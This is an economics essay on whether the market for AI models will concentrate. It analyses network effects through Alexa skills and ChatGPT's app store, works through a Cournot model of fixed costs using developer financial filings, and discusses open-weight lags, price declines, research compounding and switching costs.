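Amazon ended its payments to Alexa developers in June 2024 and said that fewer than 1% of developers were using the programmes it was closing. Slashdot's *Amazon To Stop Paying Developers To Create Apps For Alexa* adds that Amazon was winding down free cloud credits for Alexa developers. Rochet and Tirole described firms that lose money on one group and earn it back from the other. Amazon instead subsidised both groups and relied on shopping to pay for both subsidies.

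Google gave up sooner, announcing in June 2022 that it would close Conversational Actions, its equivalent of skills. It removed them on 13 June 2023, according to its *Conversational Actions sunset overview*. Rebecca Nathenson, a Google Assistant director, explained the decision in Voicebot's *Google Assistant Actions (Voice Apps) to Sunset, Focus Shifts to Android Apps*, saying that developers had to start from scratch for each voice app and that many of the apps reached few people because they had no connection to phones or the web. Google asked developers to add voice commands to their Android apps instead.

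Developers may have left because users did not come, or users may have stayed away because developers built nothing worth using. The order of events favors the first explanation. By early 2019 there were tens of thousands of skills and plenty of devices to use them on. Yet in a survey by Voicebot and Voicify, which makes tools for voice developers, half of smart speaker users said they did not look for voice apps. When Schwab closed the Google version of his app in 2022, he cited disappointing adoption, along with the platform's limited capabilities and reliability.

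The second explanation has some support too. Amazon said that four out of five Alexa users had tried an outside skill, so many people looked but found little reason to continue. Bloomberg reported that many companies built nothing for Alexa, partly because Amazon banned most advertising and they saw no clear way to earn money. Most of the successful skills came from individuals and small teams. Amazon's payments were a weak test of whether better skills would have brought users, because $60,000 a year is good money for someone with a day job but not enough to fund a studio.

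Users' lack of interest probably came first, and the limits of speech contributed to both problems. In the two-sided model, users gained almost nothing from more skills, so it hardly mattered how much developers wanted users. The number of skills was therefore a misleading measure of the indirect network effect. A better measure is the share of use that goes through outside developers' software, and how much that share rises when developers add more.

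### App stores and connectors for AI assistants

Chatbots have almost no direct network effect, because ChatGPT does not answer someone's question better when their friends use it too. INET's *Neural Network Effects*, which summarises Korinek and Vipra's work, described network effects in 2024 as weaker for AI models than for social media. Any strong effect would have to come from developers or data.

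OpenAI has tried several times to attract developers. It opened a store for customised versions of ChatGPT in January 2024, and within months Siegler was comparing its apparent troubles with Alexa's. An app store inside ChatGPT followed in December 2025. On 29 September 2026 OpenAI went further, according to 張 (2026), in *蘋果、Google小心了！OpenAI新功能發動奇襲，直指App Store商業模式*:

- Developers can build interactive panels that open in ChatGPT's sidebar while the user chats.
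- An agent called Dots, which works continuously on its own cloud computer, can connect to more than 4,000 applications.
- Businesses can spend money they have already committed to OpenAI on software from more than 30 partners, including Adobe and Salesforce.
- Subscribers can use their ChatGPT allowance in 16 other companies' tools.

OpenAI's app store has had a better start than Alexa's skill store in two respects. *Найновіші функції OpenAI спрямовані на модель магазину додатків* (Сизов, 2026) reports that ChatGPT will suggest an app during a conversation when it recognises that the app could help, so users do not have to know the app's name. Many of the partners are also established software companies that already have customers. But the number of apps is no better a guide than the number of skills was. OpenAI has also not announced how developers will be paid or what share it will take,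 so nobody knows yet whether the store will support them financially.

Open standards reduce the leader's advantage. Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in 2024. With it, a developer writes one program that lists a service's actions, such as searching a company's files or creating an invoice, and the information each one needs. Any assistant that supports the protocol can read the list and use the service. Another standard, Agent2Agent, lets AI agents from different companies communicate. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) treats both as signs of a coming economy in which agents trade with each other.

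In the share model, a common standard raises c. If a small assistant can use nearly all the services that ChatGPT can, its users miss little by not choosing ChatGPT. But a standard may not cover every feature. Alta Densidad's *OpenAI convierte a ChatGPT en una plataforma de agentes* (2026) describes ChatGPT's plugin system as open, while the new sidebar panels, the suggestions during conversations and the shared allowance are part of OpenAI's own product. The more an app's value depends on these features, the less the standard helps a rival.

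A leader might also stop supporting a common standard. Katz and Shapiro found that firms with large networks tend to oppose compatibility and small firms tend to want it. Belleflamme and Peitz calculated when this happens in a market with two firms, one of which already has locked-in customers. If the network effect is 0.2 in their model's units, the larger firm earns more from incompatibility once its locked-in customers exceed about 26% of the new customers still to be won. At 0.4, the threshold is about 12%. Most ChatGPT users are free to leave, so OpenAI has less reason to close its system than the larger firm in this model. A change in how well its apps work elsewhere would still be an early warning.

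### Whether more use makes better models

*AI and the Economy* (2026) states the usual claim that more users generate more data, which improves the product and attracts more users. It also describes an opposing effect, in which cheap AI tools give small firms abilities that only large organisations used to have, and leaves open which will be stronger.

Voice assistants are an early test of the claim, and of the European Commission's worry that data would protect market leaders. Alexa handled far more requests than any newcomer could expect, but most were simple, and another million timer requests do little to help an assistant plan a holiday. In Hagiu and Wright's terms, Amazon reached its ceiling early, and ChatGPT overtook Alexa without any of that data.

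Chatbots collect more varied data. Some of it can improve the product for everyone. When a user picks the better of two answers, edits a reply or clicks a thumbs-up, the developer can use these choices to train its next model. A user's stored history helps only that user, which gives them a reason to stay (covered in "Testing for switching costs"). Business customers improve the shared product less than one would expect from their spending. Hagiu (2024), in *Feedback loops and competitive advantage*, notes that OpenAI and others sell companies customised models whose data stays separate, so what a bank's staff teach their model does not reach other customers.

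Hagiu gives further reasons to expect a weak effect. A firm can buy data more easily than it can win users, and a newcomer can start from public data sets and open-weight models. User feedback may also be a poor signal, since a thumbs-up shows that someone liked an answer, not that the answer was right. Hagiu and Wright conclude in *Data-enabled learning* that network effects from data are usually weaker than ordinary ones and less likely to lock customers in.

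Market evidence also suggests that user data did not give OpenAI a large advantage. OpenAI has had the most chatbot users since 2022, and if their data had helped it greatly, its lead should have grown. Instead, many rivals overtook GPT-4, and ChatGPT lost almost a third of its share of web visits in a year. This evidence is indirect, because Google had its own data, money and chips, so OpenAI might have lost even more of its lead without its users' data.

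*Beyond Benchmarks* (Awan, Munaf and Noor, 2026) reports a survey of 388 active chatbot users in late 2025. In the main sample of 237 people, 158 used ChatGPT, 59 used Claude and 58 used DeepSeek. Satisfaction ratings for the three products were statistically indistinguishable, although their developers differ greatly in funding and number of users. The respondents came mostly from technology forums, nearly 80% used AI chat daily, and those who had chosen Claude presumably liked it. The survey suggests that a much larger user base does not produce a much better product for keen users, but a sample this small could easily miss a modest advantage.

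The same survey found that people whose first AI tool was ChatGPT rated it 1.34 points higher on a five-point scale than those who came to it from a competitor. Learning from data cannot explain this very large gap, because both groups use the same product. Habit is a more likely cause, and people who had already left one product may also be harder to please.

Developers could test data feedback directly by training two copies of a model, one with users' feedback and one without, and comparing them. Outsiders can look for faster progress where a developer has more users. For example, if one developer has far more Hindi users than a rival with similar computing power, and its models keep improving faster than the rival's in Hindi but not in other languages, then use is probably improving the models.

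### Why agents could be different

Agents carry out tasks instead of only answering questions, and there is a good argument that they will have network effects that chat lacks.

Agents should produce better data than chat does. Hagiu finds strong feedback where use gives clear signals and the learning is automatic, as in Google search. Chat rarely gives such signals, but an agent's work often does, because a program passes or fails its tests and a customer keeps or cancels a booking. A developer whose agents complete a hundred million bookings could learn which steps fail on which websites and apply that knowledge for every user. That knowledge goes out of date as websites change, so a rival could not catch up by buying it once.

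People may also use fewer agents than chatbots. Someone can put the same question to ChatGPT and Gemini and compare the answers, but would not want two agents to book the same flight. An agent that handles a person's email, calendar and payments works best when it has access to all of them. Belleflamme and Peitz list three conditions for tipping: strong network effects, close substitutes and users who join only one platform. Agents could meet the third condition, which chatbots currently do not.

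If people settle on one agent each, Armstrong's bottleneck appears even without tipping. A restaurant would have to deal with every major agent, and each agent's owner could charge for access to its users. This would be true even if four firms each had a quarter of the market, which gives an HHI of 2,500. People expected Amazon to gain this kind of control through Alexa.

Finally, agents may need to trust each other. *The Agentic Economy* (2025) describes "agentic walled gardens", in which a large firm gives away an assistant but restricts which other agents it can communicate with. The firm could filter out fraudulent agents and insure customers against mistakes, giving people good reasons to stay. The alternative is an open web of agents, where any agent can deal with any other and there is more competition but less protection.

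*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) helps separate the strong part of this argument from the weak part. New marketplaces used to fail because they were empty. Agents can now fill them with listings and content at almost no cost, so network effects built on that material protect the leader much less than before. A record of checked transactions, backed by audits and enforceable guarantees, is much harder to fake or copy, and each additional honest participant makes it more valuable. On this view, the agent platform to watch is the one with the best record of who can be trusted, which may not be the one with the most apps.

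*LLM Agents Are the Antidote to Walled Gardens* (2025) takes the opposite position. An agent that can read a web page and fill in a form meant for people can use a service whose owner has never built a connector for it. That would make every service partly compatible with every agent. An agent could also compare several platforms for its user, which few people have the patience to do. Neither side has much evidence yet, because agents that work continuously for ordinary consumers are new. OpenAI released Dots only in September 2026, and only to some paying customers.

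### Observations that would show tipping

| Observation | Evidence up to late 2026 |
|---|---|
| The leader's share keeps rising on one consistent measure while rivals' products are about as good | No: ChatGPT's share of web visits fell by 24 points in a year |
| People who used several assistants settle on one | Not in late 2025, when 82% of the keen users whom Awan and colleagues surveyed used at least two |
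| A rival with a good product cannot win users | No: Gemini went from 7% of web visits to 27% |
| Developers build for the leader and drop the other assistants | No good count; standards such as MCP make it cheap to keep serving the others |
| The leader raises its charges to developers and they stay | Too early: OpenAI has not announced a revenue share |
| The leader moves important functions out of the shared standard | Possibly starting, with panels that work only inside ChatGPT |
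| Rivals with similar computing power fall behind on the tasks where the leader has most users | No public test |

A rising market share is the easiest sign of network effects to measure and the easiest to misread, because a price cut or a new default on phones can also raise it. Gemini's gains, for example, may be partly due to Google's position on Android. A decline in multihoming is harder to attribute to other causes if switching remains easy. A forecaster who expects agents to tip the market should therefore ask the same people every few months how many agents they use for the same kind of task, starting before a leader emerges.

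## Testing for economies of scale

Economies of scale act on costs, so unlike network effects, they can concentrate a market even if customers don't care what others choose. Alexa and the leading AI models both cost their owners billions of dollars a year, however many requests they answer. Many forecasters have concluded that only a few companies can supply such products. Whether that is true depends on how large the market is compared with the cost, and whether the cost rises as the market grows.

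### Fixed costs, marginal costs and natural monopoly

A fixed cost stays the same however much a firm sells, while a marginal cost is the cost of supplying one more unit. For a developer of AI models, research and training are mostly fixed costs, and the chip time and electricity for one more answer are a marginal cost. Suppose a developer spends $4 billion a year on research and training, and $2 on serving each million tokens. Its average cost per million tokens is $12 if it sells 400 trillion tokens a year, and falls to $3 if it sells ten times as many.

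A market is a natural monopoly if one firm can supply all of it more cheaply than two or more firms could. Town water is the usual example, because a second company would have to dig up the same streets to lay its own pipes. Several firms may still serve such a market, because the definition concerns only the cost of supply. Two developers that train similar models duplicate each other's fixed costs, but both survive if customers pay enough to cover both sets of costs.

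John Sutton's *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991) showed that the source of the fixed cost also matters. Technology sets some fixed costs, such as the price of the smallest efficient salt works, but firms choose others, such as advertising and research, and can raise them to take customers from each other. Sutton compared 20 food and drink industries in six countries. Larger markets could hold many more firms where firms advertised little, but where they advertised heavily, a few kept a large share however big the market became, because they responded to its growth by spending more.

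### How many firms a market can pay for

A textbook model named after the 19th-century French economist Augustin Cournot turns this into a number. In it, n identical firms each decide how much to sell, the price settles at the level where everything sells, and customers spend a total of S a year whatever the price. Each firm's margin, the share of the price left after marginal cost, then works out at 1/n. The reason is that a firm with many rivals loses little when its extra sales push the price down, since most of the loss falls on the others, so all of them sell more and margins shrink. Each firm has sales of S/n, so before fixed costs it earns:

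(S/n) × (1/n) = S/n²

A firm can stay in the market only if this covers its yearly fixed cost, F. If firms keep entering until the next one would lose money, their number is about:

n = √(S/F)

With yearly sales of $100 billion and a fixed cost of $4 billion per firm, the market has room for five firms. Each sells $20 billion at a 20% margin and earns $4 billion, just enough to cover its fixed cost. If the fixed cost is $16 billion, the formula gives 2.5, so two firms survive. They earn $25 billion each before fixed costs, but a third firm would bring that down to $11 billion each, and all three would lose money.

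| Yearly sales S | Fixed cost per firm F | √(S/F) | Firms | HHI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | $4 billion | 5 | 5 | 2,000 |
| $100 billion | $16 billion | 2.5 | 2 | 5,000 |
| $400 billion | $4 billion | 10 | 10 | 1,000 |
| $400 billion | $16 billion | 5 | 5 | 2,000 |
| $400 billion | $64 billion | 2.5 | 2 | 5,000 |

When a market quadruples in size, it supports twice as many firms if F stays the same, but no more than before if F also quadruples. If F grows faster than sales, the number of firms falls even as the market grows. A forecast that fast-growing demand will make room for many frontier AI developers therefore also needs to include a prediction of F.

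The result depends on the assumptions. If identical firms compete on price instead of quantity, like the petrol stations in the first section, competition between two of them pushes margins to zero, so only one can cover its fixed costs. If customers see real differences between the products, margins stay above 1/n and the market can support more firms. The model also covers only one year, but investors often fund a firm that loses money now because they expect its sales to grow.

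### Voice assistants had the costs without the sales

Amazon projected fixed costs of $4.2 billion for Alexa in 2021, so a single independent supplier with the same costs would have needed at least $4.2 billion a year in direct revenue. Amazon sold the devices at about cost. At the buying rates in the 2018 leak, shopping through 113 million Echo devices would have come to about $80 million, and only part of that would have been profit. Even if all of it had been, the formula gives:

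√(0.08/4.2) ≈ 0.14

The market could not pay for one supplier, let alone the three that led it.

Three suppliers with Amazon's costs would have needed nine times $4.2 billion, or about $38 billion a year. OC&C forecast $40 billion of US voice shopping for 2022, but that figure counts the full price of the goods. If an assistant's owner kept a 10% commission, $40 billion of orders would bring in $4 billion, slightly too little for one supplier. US voice shopping would have had to be several times larger than forecast to support several independent assistants, and it was far smaller.

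The formula was right about independent suppliers, since every leading assistant belonged to a company with large profits from other businesses, but it was wrong about the number of assistants because those companies kept funding theirs.

### What it costs to stay at the frontier

*The End of the Foundation Model Era* (Grogan, 2026) collects estimates of what OpenAI spent to train its models. The estimates rise from $43,000 for GPT-2 in 2019 to $4–5 million for GPT-3, $60–100 million for GPT-4 and about $500 million for GPT-4.5 in early 2025, a more than 10,000-fold increase in six years.

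Such estimates are rough. Vipra and Korinek (2024), in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, put the cost of Google's Gemini at about $630 million, three quarters of it for computing power ("compute"). Seven months later, the revised paper put the compute cost at $130 million. They also reported that training costs had grown 3.1-fold a year for 15 years, and thought a trillion-dollar model by 2030 was conceivable. Continuing that trend from 2023 gives a 2030 cost of $1.7 trillion starting from $630 million, but about $360 billion starting from $130 million.

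The cost of a single training run has also become a worse measure of what a developer spends. Korinek and Vipra point out that most estimates leave out the trial runs before the final one. OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less initial compute than GPT-4.5 and relied more on later stages of training, according to Grogan.

Company-wide spending is a better guide. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Anthropic's compute spending is growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI committed to about $50 billion of compute for 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget.

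These totals mix fixed and marginal costs, because the same chips can train a model or serve customers. Epoch AI separated the two for 2025, using leaked figures for Anthropic and share-sale documents for two Chinese developers:

| Millions of dollars | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, January–September 2025 | Z.ai, January–June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 4,500 | 53 | 27 |
| Compute for research and training | 4,100 | 142 | 183 |
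| Compute for serving customers | 2,700 | 38 | 9 |
| Total expenses | 9,700 | 314 | 312 |

All three earned more from customers than it cost to serve them, so their losses came from research and staff. Anthropic kept 40% of its revenue after serving costs and had about $7 billion of other expenses. At that margin, it would have needed $17.5 billion in annual revenue to break even. It took in almost that much in the third quarter of 2026 alone, but still made an operating loss because its spending had risen too. Sutton's theory predicts this pattern for fixed costs that firms choose.

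Anthropic published those results on 2 November 2026 in a filing for its planned share sale. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports revenue of $17 billion, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, and operating expenses of $17.5 billion. The operating loss was $567 million, after a profit of $974 million in the second quarter. Anthropic mainly blamed compute bought at short notice, which costs much more than long-term supply, and also cited $2 billion of charges for matching employees' donations. The net loss was $23.3 billion, but it is a poor measure of the business's performance because most of it was an accounting charge.

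The filing also disclosed about $895 billion of spending commitments, mostly for compute and infrastructure. According to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026), Anthropic has to pay $69.8 billion by the end of September 2027, slightly more than a year's revenue at the third quarter's rate. A further $378 billion is due between then and the end of 2030, or about $116 billion a year. The rest extends to 2045.

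Long chip contracts turn a marginal cost into a fixed one. A developer that rents chips by the month can cut its bill when customers leave, but one that has signed for years must keep paying unless it can resell the capacity. If its chips stand idle, it has a strong reason to cut prices, as an airline does with empty seats. If several developers are in this position when demand is lower than expected, prices could fall far enough to force some of them out of the market.

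So far investors have covered the gap. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026 and Anthropic $65 billion in May. Some of this money comes from firms that sell compute. Grogan reports that Amazon invested $8 billion in Anthropic, which then spent heavily on Amazon's cloud and chips. Grogan sees this mainly as a way to inflate valuations. It also means that a cloud company may keep a developer in business to keep its orders, so the market can hold more developers than their own sales would support.

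### How many laboratories frontier AI can pay for

Applying the formula to frontier AI requires an assumption about how much of Anthropic's compute now goes to research, because nobody outside the company knows. If half does, Anthropic has about $5 billion of fixed compute costs and $5.5 billion of staff and other costs each quarter, excluding the donation charge, or roughly $40 billion a year. Quarterly serving costs of $5 billion on revenue of $17 billion leave a margin of about 70%.

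The table shows the total sales a market would need to support different numbers of developers, each spending $40 billion a year. The middle column uses the formula, in which margins fall to 1/n as firms enter. The last column assumes margins stay at 70%.

| Developers | Sales needed if margins fall to 1/n | Sales needed if margins stay at 70% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | $160 billion | $114 billion |
| 3 | $360 billion | $171 billion |
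| 5 | $1,000 billion | $286 billion |

Anthropic's sales were running at about $68 billion a year. Epoch AI counted five developers at the frontier of compute in late 2025: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Anthropic and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI. Whether the market can pay for all five depends mostly on margins, and so on how much customers think the models differ. Google and Meta can also pay from their advertising profits, so they may stay even if the market cannot support them.

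The other uncertainty is whether sales will outgrow fixed costs. Anthropic's revenue grew about twelvefold in the year to the third quarter, while its spending on compute and infrastructure grew almost fivefold. If the whole market had grown like this, it could support more developers than a year before. But some of Anthropic's growth probably came from winning rivals' customers, which does not increase S. The latest quarter was also less favorable, with revenue growing by 47% and expenses by 65%. Without the donation charge, expenses grew by 46%.

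Neither can keep growing at these rates. Anthropic told investors it does not expect comparable revenue growth to continue, and Epoch AI notes that the world already invests nearly $1 trillion a year in AI infrastructure. If Anthropic's compute spending kept growing fourfold a year, it would rise from $40 billion to more than $2.5 trillion in three years.

### Korinek and Vipra's expectations

Korinek and Vipra have made the most thorough economic argument that frontier AI will become concentrated, and they revised it as the market changed. The first version, *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (Vipra and Korinek, 2023), argued that the most capable models would tend towards natural monopoly, with intense competition among models behind the frontier. The April 2024 draft described a tendency towards concentration. By November 2024 they described fierce competition, with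 economies of scale that "may create a tendency towards greater market concentration in the future".

Their argument starts from compute. Researchers had found scaling laws, which are regular relationships between the compute that goes into a model and how well it performs. These made the return on spending more predictable, which encouraged developers to outspend one another. Developers also benefit from economies of scope. One model can serve many industries, so a developer can spread its cost over legal work, programming and travel planning.

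In their view, data and talent add to the advantage of large firms. Developers were running out of good public text, and many websites had begun to block the programs that collect it. Companies such as Google and Meta own large private stores of text and video. Other developers can use models to generate training data, but the compute this takes adds to their costs. Skilled researchers prefer to work where there is plenty of compute, so newcomers have to pay more to hire them.

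Korinek and Vipra saw two routes from these advantages to market power. One was tipping, as had happened with earlier digital platforms, where many firms entered and lost money for years until only one or a few survived and could raise prices. The other was vertical integration, in which one company works at several layers of the stack. A cloud company that owns or controls a model developer could deny compute to the developer's rivals or favor its own model in office software.

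They also saw what could prevent this. They wrote that the number of developers a market of a given size can support was "shrinking fast", but that the market was growing too, and they did not know which change would be faster. In terms of the formula, the question is whether S or F grows faster.

By October 2026 the leading models had similar scores. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that the independent tester Artificial Analysis gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 a score of 58, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro 55, and three models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google 53 each.

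| Expectation | Date | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The most capable models tend towards natural monopoly | 2023 | No sign of it: at least four developers have models of similar quality |
| Competition is intense behind the frontier | 2023 | Right |
| OpenAI and Google are far ahead, and it is unclear whether others can compete | April 2024 | Others could: Anthropic, sixth on the draft's list, had the top score in October 2026 |
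| Training costs keep tripling for at least three to five years | April 2024 | On course for total compute spending; unclear for single training runs |
| A market of a given size supports fewer developers | November 2024 | Cannot be scored yet: the market has also grown |
| Cloud companies and developers integrate | November 2024 | Partly right: Google does both, but Anthropic and OpenAI remain separate companies |

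The evidence supports the theory's prediction of rising costs but not its prediction about who could pay them, because capital turned out to be much easier to raise than the 2023 version implied. Some developers did drop out. In March 2024, Microsoft hired the co-founders and most of the staff of Inflection AI, fourth on the April 2024 list, and paid the company $650 million in a licensing deal. Korinek and Vipra thought rising costs had played an important role in this and in similar deals by Amazon and Google. But xAI, now part of SpaceX, had a model in the top three within 17 months of its founding.

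Anthropic is also integrating on its own, by building dedicated infrastructure to replace some of the compute it rents. Compute makes up more than half of its expenses, so a developer that gets it cheaply has a large advantage. Akimitsu argues that a higher price for a concentrated input usually matters little, because each input is a small share of the final cost, and that the main danger is losing the supply. Compute is an exception to the point about price.

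### Open-weight models and new laboratories

If a rival can soon match any model and publish it for free, a lead is worth less. Estimates of how soon vary with what they measure:

- Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated on 3 December that Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the proprietary frontier and Amazon's Ergo 177 days.
- Epoch AI put the average lag since January 2026 at four months on its index of general capability. An earlier Epoch AI estimate was three months.
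- In cybersecurity, the lag was six to seven months in October 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.
- *How far behind are open models?* compared 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months on public ones but eight to ten months on private ones.

The difference between public and private benchmarks matters because developers can train on questions that have been public for a while, on purpose or by accident. The private figure is probably closer to what a customer would notice. All of these estimates cover only released models.

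The lag determines how quickly a developer must earn back its spending. Suppose a new model costs $4 billion to develop and customers stop paying extra for it once an open-weight model matches it. The developer has to earn $1 billion a month from its advantage if its lead lasts four months, but only $400 million a month if it lasts ten. Epoch AI concluded in 2025 that a firm would struggle to keep an advantage with a fixed level of capability, and would have to keep improving its models or compete on other services. Open-weight models make it easier to enter behind the frontier, but they push the leaders to spend more to stay ahead, which raises F.

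Entry behind the frontier is cheap by comparison. China's six leading AI companies earn about 10% as much AI revenue as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, according to Epoch AI, yet the best Chinese models are only months behind. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) also lists recent models from DeepSeek, Meta and the phone maker Xiaomi among the strong performers. Moonshot charges $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, half the price of Claude Opus 5.5. Few of these companies are probably covering their costs, though. In 2025 MiniMax spent about six times its revenue and Z.ai more than eleven times.

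Grogan takes this as proof that scale gives no lasting advantage. The main evidence is DeepSeek's R1 model, which matched OpenAI's o1 in January 2025 at a reported training cost of under $6 million. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had projected that frontier training runs would cost $5–10 billion by 2025 or 2026. The two figures aren't comparable, because DeepSeek's is the cost of matching an existing model and leaves out earlier research, while Amodei was projecting what developers would spend to get ahead.

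Events since Grogan's paper came out in March 2026 also count against it. Grogan expected valuations to fall as models became a commodity, but Anthropic's rose from $380 billion in February to $965 billion in May, and its revenue more than tripled between the first and third quarters. Many customers evidently pay for a lead of a few months. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* predicts that open models will gain share in repetitive automated tasks and that their long-run path will depend more on economics than ability. That would split the market into a small group of expensive leaders and a crowded field behind them, much as Vipra and Korinek predicted in 2023.

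### What falling prices say about competition

*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen about 13-fold a year, based on the cheapest model that could reach a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 scored 75% on a set of PhD-level science questions at about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna scored as well for $0.0004 a question, about 725 times less. Earlier research cited in *The Price of Progress* (2025) found rates from about threefold to 1,000-fold a year, depending on the test and the level of performance.

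Falling prices may not be evidence of competition, because a firm's earnings before fixed costs, S/n², do not depend on marginal cost. If the cost of serving an answer falls by a factor of 13 and total spending stays the same, the market supports as many firms as before. A monopolist with better technology would also cut its prices, though by less than competing firms would. Forecasters should look at margins, where the evidence is mixed. In late 2024 Korinek and Vipra found prices close to serving costs, while Anthropic's margin was 40% in 2025 and probably higher in 2026.

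The timing of the price falls is more informative. Roodman and Bye found that the cost of a given level of performance falls 75-fold a year just after a model first reaches it, and about fivefold a year two years later. One explanation they offer is that the first developer briefly charges a premium, which competition and better technology then remove. This fits the evidence that open-weight models catch up within months. It also fits Anthropic's filing, which shows that price cuts on new models and contractual discounts reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. That is small next to $17 billion, so price competition has not yet hurt the company much.

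Nils Lehr, a reader of Roodman and Bye's article, objected that investors' losses subsidise these prices, so the fall in prices overstates technical progress. The 2025 figures weaken this objection, because Anthropic's customers paid more than it cost to serve them. But those payments did not cover the research, and if investors stopped funding it, developers would have to charge more or do less research.

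Cheaper models can also help the leaders. Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, argues that open models are less of a threat than they appear, because the leading developers' own models also become cheaper at every level of performance. A company considering replacing an expensive Claude model with Kimi can also choose a smaller Claude model, and may prefer to stay with a supplier it knows. An open-weight model therefore has to beat the leader's cheaper models as well as its best one.

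### Whether a research lead compounds

Korinek and Vipra's strongest reason to expect a single winner is that AI models now help develop their successors. A laboratory with a better internal model should improve its next model faster, which would widen its lead and speed up its research again. They called this an intelligence feedback loop and thought it could produce a monopoly if further progress did not become harder too quickly.

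A small model shows what the claim requires. Let the leader be G points ahead on some index of capability. Through faster research, a lead adds a fraction b to itself each year, after allowing for the rising difficulty of progress. Followers also close a fraction k of the gap each year by hiring the leader's staff, reading its papers, training on its model's answers and renting the model itself. Next year's gap is then:

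G × (1 + b − k)

If G is 8 points, b is 0.5 and k is 0.2, the gap is about 13.5 points after two years. If k is 0.8, the gap shrinks to about 4 points. Self-reinforcing research therefore widens the lead only if the leader's advantage grows faster than its rivals can copy it.

Early history suggests that copying was faster. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in summer 2022 and released it in March 2023, so its staff had the world's best model to themselves for more than half a year. Many rivals had nonetheless surpassed GPT-4 by late 2024. But this is weak evidence about the future because GPT-4 could do little research. Today's models can do much more, and OpenAI's researchers are using them heavily. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that the value of the work done by their coding agents, at OpenAI's customer prices, had been doubling roughly every month.

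That figure measures the researchers' usage, not how much faster they progress. Agents may try many poor ideas, and testing most ideas still takes chips and time. Doubling every month would mean a 4,096-fold rise in a year, so the trend must end soon. Rivals have coding agents too, including ones they can rent from the leader, so the leader's private advantage is only the difference between its internal model and the best model that others can use. For this reason, Korinek and Vipra suggested that governments could require leading companies to give outsiders quick access to their most capable tools.

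The copying rate may also be falling. Korinek and Vipra observed that developers have published much less about their methods since ChatGPT came out. Interconnects suggests that closed laboratories could pull ahead by continuously training models on user feedback, which developers that only publish their weights do not receive.

The lag in months, the obvious measure of whether a lead is compounding, can mislead. If models improve by two points a month, a follower four months behind trails by eight points. If AI doubles the pace of research for everyone, the same four-month lag becomes a 16-point gap. The lag would look stable while the leader's product moved further ahead in ways customers could notice.

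Epoch AI's earlier estimate was that open-weight models were three months and about seven points behind closed ones, and its estimate for 2026 was four months and eight points. Both gaps widened slightly, as they would in the early stages of compounding, but a single strong release could reverse a change that small. These estimates also compare open models with closed ones, and a monopoly would require one closed developer to pull ahead of the other closed developers as well.

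A better test would track the gap in points between the best and second-best developers on private benchmarks, and the time between finishing a model and releasing it. If a leader started reserving its best models for its own researchers for much longer than the half year before GPT-4's release, and the gap kept widening, its advantage would probably have begun to compound.

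## Testing for switching costs

A developer that loses its technical lead can still keep its customers if switching is difficult. Thompson expected this to protect Alexa, because households with several compatible appliances would not want to start again with another assistant. People now expect companies that build software around one AI model, and consumers whose chat history is stored with one chatbot, to stay for the same reason. If they are right, switching costs will tend to preserve whatever market shares exist when customers settle on a provider.

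### Low prices first, higher prices later

Klemperer (1995) showed that switching costs give a firm market power over its existing customers. *Coordination and Lock-In* (Farrell and Klemperer, 2006) describes how firms, anticipating this, compete for new customers with introductory offers and price wars because each customer will be worth more later.

Suppose a supplier spends $100 a year to serve a customer, and switching suppliers costs the customer $30. In the second year, the current supplier can charge up to $130 before a rival's offer of $100 becomes better. Two equally good suppliers will therefore bid for a new customer until one charges $70 in the first year. The customer pays $200 over two years, the same as without a switching cost. But a newcomer must be able to afford the first-year loss, which favors firms with cash.

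This example assumes that suppliers can charge old and new customers different prices. If they charge everyone the same, they want a high price to profit from existing customers and a low one to win more. Economists generally assumed that the first motive was stronger. Dubé, Hitsch and Rossi (2006), in *Do Switching Costs Make Markets Less Competitive?*, found that switching costs may lower prices. In the 2009 journal version, they calibrated their model with data on packaged goods that people buy often and tend to rebuy out of habit. Cabral (2008), in *Small Switching Costs Lead to Lower Prices*, argued that the result holds fairly generally when switching costs are small.

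A version of the line model used for network effects shows why. Two suppliers are equally good, each customer's taste changes from year to year, and switching suppliers costs $3. The present supplier can charge $1 more than it otherwise would, and the rival has to charge $1 less to compensate customers for moving. These two changes almost cancel out, but the present supplier earns about $2 a year more from each customer than the rival does, so a year earlier both would have cut their prices by about $2 to become the present supplier. The argument fails when the switching cost is large, because suppliers then stop competing for each other's customers.

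Switching costs can also keep prices up. US businesses once lost their advertised toll-free 800 numbers if they changed phone company. Viard, in *Do switching costs make markets more or less competitive?*, found that AT&T and MCI cut their prices when customers gained the right to take their numbers with them, and cut them most on large contracts. A forecaster therefore can't assume in advance whether switching costs will raise or lower prices.

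Growth weakens lock-in. If spending in a market triples in a year, two thirds of it is new. A newcomer that wins half of the new spending and none of the old ends the year with a third of the market. Growth weakens lock-in less when it comes from existing customers, who may buy more from the supplier they have.

### Changing supplier and using several

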